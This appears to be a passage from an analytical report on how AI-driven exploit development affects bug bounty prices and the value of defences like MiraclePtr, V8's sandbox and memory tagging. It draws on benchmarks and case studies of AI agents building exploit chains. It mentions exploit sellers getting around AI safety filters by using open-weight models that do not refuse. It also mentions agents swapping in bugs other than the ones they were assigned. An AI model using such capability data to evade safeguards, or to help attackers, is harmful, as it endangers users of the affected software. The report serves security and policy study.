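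The most informative of these rewards concern MiraclePtr, a Chrome defence against use-after-free bugs. MiraclePtr keeps freed memory from being reused while a protected pointer still refers to it. It works outside the renderer, the sandboxed process that handles web pages. In late 2024, Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered up to $25,000 for a basic report of memory corruption in an unsandboxed process, but only $1,000 to $2,000 for a use-after-free covered by MiraclePtr, which they classed as "highly mitigated". From Chrome 128 onward, Google stopped treating such bugs as security issues and paid nothing for them. SecurityWeek reported that Google had raised the reward for bypassing MiraclePtr from $100,115 to $250,128.

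This is the best support for the mitigation argument in any of the price lists. Two bugs of the same kind can sit in the same process, and a researcher earns nothing for the one the defence covers. A researcher who turned a new use-after-free into a working exploit and also found a new bypass could collect up to $250,000 for the exploit and $250,128 for the bypass.

Google paid far less for most bypasses. It paid at most $20,000 for escaping the V8 sandbox, an inner barrier around Chrome's JavaScript engine, and at most $5,000 in its general category for mitigation bypasses. MiraclePtr bypasses probably earned more because Google relied on MiraclePtr much more heavily. With MiraclePtr in place, Google had stopped treating a whole class of bugs as security problems, and a bypass could make many of them dangerous at once, but it did not yet consider the V8 sandbox a full security boundary.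 The value of a bypass seems to depend on both how many bugs it makes usable and how hard it is to find.

### Google's 2026 revision

In spring 2026 Google changed its rewards in response to AI. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the base reward for a memory-safety bug in Chrome fell to $500, with multipliers for bugs that are easier to reach or exploit. The top Android reward rose from $1 million to $1.5 million for a zero-click attack that takes over the Titan M2, a separate security chip in Pixel phones, and keeps control after a restart.

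Google then reversed part of the Chrome cut in October. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) lists the new amounts, which Google also applied to pending reports filed after 30 April.

| Chrome submission | Late 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-corruption bug, basic report | up to $7,000 to $25,000, depending on the process | $500, then $2,000 from October |
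| Controlled write in the renderer | up to $50,000 | up to $8,000 from October |
| Controlled write in a more privileged process | up to $70,000 to $90,000 | up to $20,000 from October |
| Controlled write outside the V8 sandbox | $20,000 | $5,000 from October |
| Full chain | up to $250,000 for the sandbox escape, plus up to $55,000 for the renderer exploit | up to $250,000 |
| MiraclePtr bypass | $250,128 | $250,128 |

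This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the question. AI made bug discovery cheaper for everyone at the same time, and a single buyer then sharply cut its rewards for simple bugs and raised those for the hardest complete attacks on Android, as the mitigation argument predicts.

Google gives a less specific explanation in its announcement, which HotHardware quotes, saying that it is prioritising categories that AI tools still have trouble finding. If good bugs are scarce, such bugs would be valuable whether or not a mitigation makes them harder to exploit. The Android increases also look like a general change of emphasis. The reward for an exploit without persistence rose from $500,000 to $750,000, and the reward for stealing data from the secure element rose from $250,000 to $375,000. Both rose by exactly 50 percent, which would be a strange coincidence if Google had estimated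 the difficulty of each attack separately.

The work of reviewing reports can explain the fall in Chrome's base reward without any change in exploitability. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source programme after a flood of automated submissions, many of them invalid. A low reward discourages people from submitting unchecked model output. So $500 probably understates what a genuine bug was worth to Google, and the October increase suggests that Google thought it had cut too far. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) says the new emphasis is on complex memory-safety bugs.

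Some of the cuts count against the mitigation argument. Google dropped its bonuses for running code in the renderer and for reading and writing memory at will, because AI had made such finds "almost routine", according to Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026). Both require exploiting a bug as well as finding it. The reward for a controlled write outside the V8 sandbox, which is itself a mitigation, fell by three-quarters. The full-chain reward may also have fallen. Under the old rules, a sandbox escape alone could earn $250,000, plus $55,000 if the researcher also supplied the renderer exploit, whereas the maximum for the whole chain is now $250,000.

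The cost of building a chain seems to have fallen much further than the reward. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) says that XBOW's chain was the first to earn the $250,000 under the new rules, and that before AI a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build it. At an assumed $15,000 per person per month, that is $360,000 to $540,000 in labour, more than the reward. XBOW's AI bill for the six days was about $40,000, although its staff had already spent months on earlier work. Google has left the reward at $250,000 so far. If chains like this become as common as renderer exploits, Google will have the same reason to cut the reward that it had in spring.

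Google paid a record $17.1 million across its reward programmes in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026, despite lower payments for individual reports, according to its announcement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. To spend more, it must buy many more reports or more of the expensive ones.

### Attacks on softer targets

If phones and browsers have become too expensive to attack, we would expect attackers to turn to other products. Pesoli and colleagues report that Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, 48 percent of them in enterprise technology. That category includes the edge devices for which Crowdfense offers comparatively little.

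If demand alone set the price, exploits that attackers use this much should be expensive. Their low price suggests that they are easy to supply, either because the products have weaker defences or because they contain many usable bugs. However, the count includes only detected attacks, so it may miss a carefully hidden attack on one person's phone.

Attackers also have alternatives to zero-days. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 22 percent of breaches began with stolen or abused credentials, 20 percent with exploited vulnerabilities and 16 percent with phishing. These alternatives limit what anyone will pay for an exploit against a company. They work less well against one careful person's phone, which may be partly why phone exploits cost so much more.

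Partial figures for 2026 show few exploited zero-days in Chrome or Apple devices. *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google patched the year's sixth exploited Chrome zero-day on 3 September. *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Apple patched its second of the year later that month, a flaw used in highly targeted attacks. At that pace Chrome would end the year with about nine exploited zero-days, whereas Google fixed 353 flaws in one October release. The mitigation argument predicts such a low number, but it would also result if vendors are now fixing the usable bugs before attackers get to them.

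## How AI has performed against hardened targets

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has built a complete attack on a current browser without expert guidance. In the test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff gave the model a goal, the browser's source code and ordinary research tools, let it run up to 64 subagents at once, and stepped in only for safety and to check results. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain using bugs it had found itself. Experts then noticed that the test build lacked some of the mitigations in the public release. Astra took another 12 hours to make the chain work on the release version. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the chain escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file.

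Those 12 hours are a rare direct measurement of how much mitigations slow an AI attacker. They added about 40 percent to the time. This was a single run, and OpenAI does not name the browser or the missing mitigations, which may have been minor. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can find bugs but not get past defences. In a second test, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

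Irregular, an outside tester, got weaker results than OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, says that the model solved 86 of 226 tasks on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did not solve any of the hardest tasks or break into any fully hardened target. The model exploited a new bug in a common browser's JavaScript engine, with the browser's content sandbox switched off. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app that may only read text messages to change or delete them, which is far from controlling the device. OpenAI's browser test may have succeeded because of its large budget, and the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Neither company describes a full exploit chain against a phone.

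### Switching the defences on and off

Measuring how much of an attacker's work a mitigation undoes requires testing the same bugs with and without it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 known bugs, of which 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each bug, an AI agent received the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. It then had two hours to run unauthorised code and use it to retrieve a secret. The researchers first ran the tasks with the defences off, then turned the defences on and reran the tasks each model had solved. The defences included random memory layouts, V8's heap sandbox and limits on which parts of the kernel an ordinary program can reach.

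| Model | Solved, defences off | Still solved, defences on | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |

The defences stopped most exploits from every model, which must be true for the mitigation argument to hold, but they stopped a smaller share from the stronger models. In the cost model, they multiplied the cost of finding a working exploit by 18 for GPT-5.4, about 6 for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 for Mythos Preview. The same defences therefore raised the cost less as the models improved. None of Opus 4.6's 15 exploits survived, but this is weak evidence about the trend, because a sample that small is compatible with a true survival rate of up to 18 percent.

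The surviving shares are probably too low, because some exploits would have failed the second time with the defences still off. Lee and Brumley (2026) found in *ExploitBench*, a similar benchmark, that Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two out of three tries on bugs it could exploit at all. If the same held here, about 105 of its 157 exploits would have worked again without any defences, and the 45 survivors would be 43 percent of those.

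Wang and colleagues also counted a success only if the agent used the bug it had been given. Mythos Preview fetched the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but they used a different bug in 69 and 90 of those tasks, respectively. In most of these cases the agent had come across a more powerful flaw nearby. Occasionally it abandoned the given bug as unusable and searched for another. A real attacker could use either bug. The two-hour limit also limited Mythos Preview's results. In six-hour runs it kept adding exploits without levelling off, while Opus 4.6 stopped at about 15 after half an hour.

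GPT-5.5 cost $34.55 per task on average, or about $31,000 for the whole set, which is roughly $260 for each bug it exploited with the defences off. If tasks cost the same with the defences on, each exploit that still worked would cost about $1,500. Crowdfense offered $3 million for an attack on Chrome, about 2,000 times as much.

ExploitGym's exploits are very different from the zero-days sold on the market, though. Its agents started from known bugs, and V8 ran as a standalone program, so escaping the engine did not mean escaping the browser. The targets included no phones, and the defences did not include pointer authentication or memory tagging. The defences that ExploitGym did test are old enough that people have published ways past them, and the agents reused some of those. The results are therefore better evidence of how well ageing mitigations hold up than of how well a new one would.

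GPT-5.4 received a V8 bug that looked unpromising because it crashed only a special debugging build and caused a harmless error in the normal one. The model turned the bug into full code execution when the defences were off, but failed when they were on.

Newer models do better overall. A table in noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives ExploitGym scores of 42.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 30.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 30.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17.5 percent, but the scores are not directly comparable because OpenAI used a revised set of 869 tasks and limited tokens (the units of text a model produces) instead of time. An overall score also doesn't show whether the surviving share has risen above 29 percent.

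### Getting out of V8's sandbox

Lee and Brumley looked more closely at where models get stuck. They gave nine models 41 known V8 bugs, along with the patches that fixed them, and left on all of the released engine's defences, including the heap sandbox. They scored progress in 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to running the attacker's own program. Each model had three tries per bug. The table shows the number of bugs on which the leading models reached each stage.

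| Model | Triggered the bug | Gained a primitive inside the sandbox | Gained a primitive outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The models available to the public in May 2026 could trigger bugs and often gain some control inside the sandbox, but they almost never escaped it. This is the pattern we would expect if the mitigation argument were right, but it does not appear in the row for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners.

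Published counts differ. Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which the test software gave the models hints about pacing, and Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 bugs in that version. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic publication, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) combine the two versions and get 21 of 41. In Lee and Brumley's paper, GPT-5.5 succeeded on one bug, and only when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Cheng and colleagues cite a public leaderboard on which the only other successful model, which they do not name but is evidently GPT-5.5, succeeded on two bugs.

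Mythos Preview spent most of its effort getting past the defences. In its successful runs, it could usually read and write memory inside the sandbox by about turn 60 (a turn is one step of reasoning plus one action), and it finished between turns 110 and 200. Its 123 tries cost $204 each, or about $25,000 in total, which comes to $1,400 for each bug it exploited. A Google contest pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for such a bug against the current version of V8. This comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it should, because the 41 bugs come from a tracker of V8 exploits and are probably easier to exploit than most. For the same reason, they cannot be used to estimate what share of bugs in general is usable.

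Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a bug whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed the approach it used with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Brokers' customers pay extra for this kind of reliability.

Mythos Preview's success also depended less on the kind of bug. Its 18 successes covered several families of flaws, while the weaker models made most of their progress on one. If this holds more widely, better models find more bugs and also make a larger share of them usable, which weakens the case that good bugs are inherently scarce.

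Anthropic saw a similar jump with Firefox. Cheng and colleagues write that the strongest models of February 2026, those of Opus 4.6's generation, could barely build exploits even with most defences disabled. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, working alone, then turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into exploits that run an attacker's code. These are not zero-days, because they were built from patches, but they show how little time users now have to install a patch. In 2020 the security firm Mandiant found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 already patched vulnerabilities.

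By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI thinks the score is inflated because the model may have seen the older bugs in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the bug it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze reports that Astra scored 39 percent on this test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5 percent. Familiarity with the older bugs probably explains a good part of the gap between Astra's two scores, though the newer bugs may also be harder. Astra also found two previously unknown bugs during the new test and used them in its exploits.

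Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a Firefox test. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it is better at finding vulnerabilities. It is also cheaper to run, which further lowers the cost of discovery.

### Calif's attack on memory tagging

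Neither ExploitGym nor ExploitBench includes memory tagging, so the evidence on it comes from individual cases. The most informative is Calif's Mac exploit. Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April 2026, and by 1 May he and two colleagues had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of an M5 Mac with MIE on.

The team worked with Mythos Preview throughout. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting past MIE without human help was harder because the defence was new. The team used its own expertise for that part.

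Three people for a week cost about $10,000, plus the AI bill, at the $15,000 per person per month assumed earlier for XBOW's Chrome chain. The cost model's starting point was $250,000 of engineering per stage. The true cost was higher than $10,000 because Calif had already been studying how to build exploits that survive memory tagging, but it was probably not 25 times higher.

This is a poor guide to the price of an iPhone attack, because Calif's exploit starts from an account on the Mac and so corresponds only to the last stage of a remote attack on a phone. Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026), in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge*, also call the two bugs "especially, though not uniquely, powerful". Calif had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March but does not say how many of the others it tried to exploit, so two out of 38 is not an estimate of the usable share.

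Once Apple had shipped fixes, in July, Calif published the two bugs and invited people and AI systems to build their own exploit from them. The security researcher Matt Suiche gave the task to Twinkle, an agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). *Calif MIE, Part I*, Twinkle's account of the attempt, describes 43 hours of active work over several days. Suiche commented on progress but left the technical choices to the agent. Twinkle gained a limited ability to read and write kernel memory, but had not gained full control when the account appeared in August.

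This failure is weak evidence about memory tagging. The agent attacked a virtual machine, and its account lists pointer authentication and several other defences as active but does not mention tagging. The random layout of kernel memory, a much older defence, stopped the agent, and the account suggests that a busy physical Mac would have been easier to attack. Still, the agent did not have to search for the bugs, because it was given ones that somebody had already found. Even then, its open-weight model could not finish in 43 hours what Calif's experts and Mythos Preview had finished in about five days.

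### Scarce experts or plentiful bugs

Calif's experience may mean that getting past a good new mitigation still takes experts. AI then makes them faster, but there are few of them, and the price of a chain depends on their time. It may instead mean that the number of bugs matters more. Calif argues that as AI finds more bugs, some will inevitably be powerful enough to survive MIE. In that case, cheaper bug discovery can cancel out a mitigation.

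The second reading fits Calif's description of the discovery as accidental. It also fits the ExploitGym agents that dropped a poor bug for a better one. GPT-6 Astra's attack on the hardened operating system may be another example. According to the system card, Astra found several bugs and needed only one, but OpenAI's post two days earlier describes a chain that combined several.

But a large supply of bugs helps an attacker only if enough of them can be exploited despite the target's mitigations. Apple says flaws that can survive MIE are extremely rare. If Apple is right, an attacker could search very cheaply and still run out of bugs before finding one. The attacker also has to recognise a promising bug, which may be part of what Calif's experts contributed.

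The first reading has become less plausible since May. In September, Astra got past the defences of both a browser and an operating system, though OpenAI had barred its experts from giving the model any ideas. It is now doubtful that getting past ordinary hardening still requires a human specialist. This is less clear for memory tagging, because OpenAI has not disclosed the configuration of the system that Astra attacked.

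In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Exploit development would then need far less specialist skill and become "increasingly commoditized". Anthropic sells such models, including to defenders, so it benefits if people think they are powerful.

The capability has arrived on schedule, but access to it is still restricted. OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work at first, and then to include more defenders. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Such safeguards can work well. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked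 GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88 percent of tasks, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

Exploit sellers without approved access therefore have to get around the safeguards or use open-weight models. Twinkle's account gives this as the reason for choosing Kimi K3, which does not refuse security work. Until a freely available model can do what Mythos Preview did in spring, part of the scarcity that keeps exploits expensive comes from AI companies' access rules rather than device defences.
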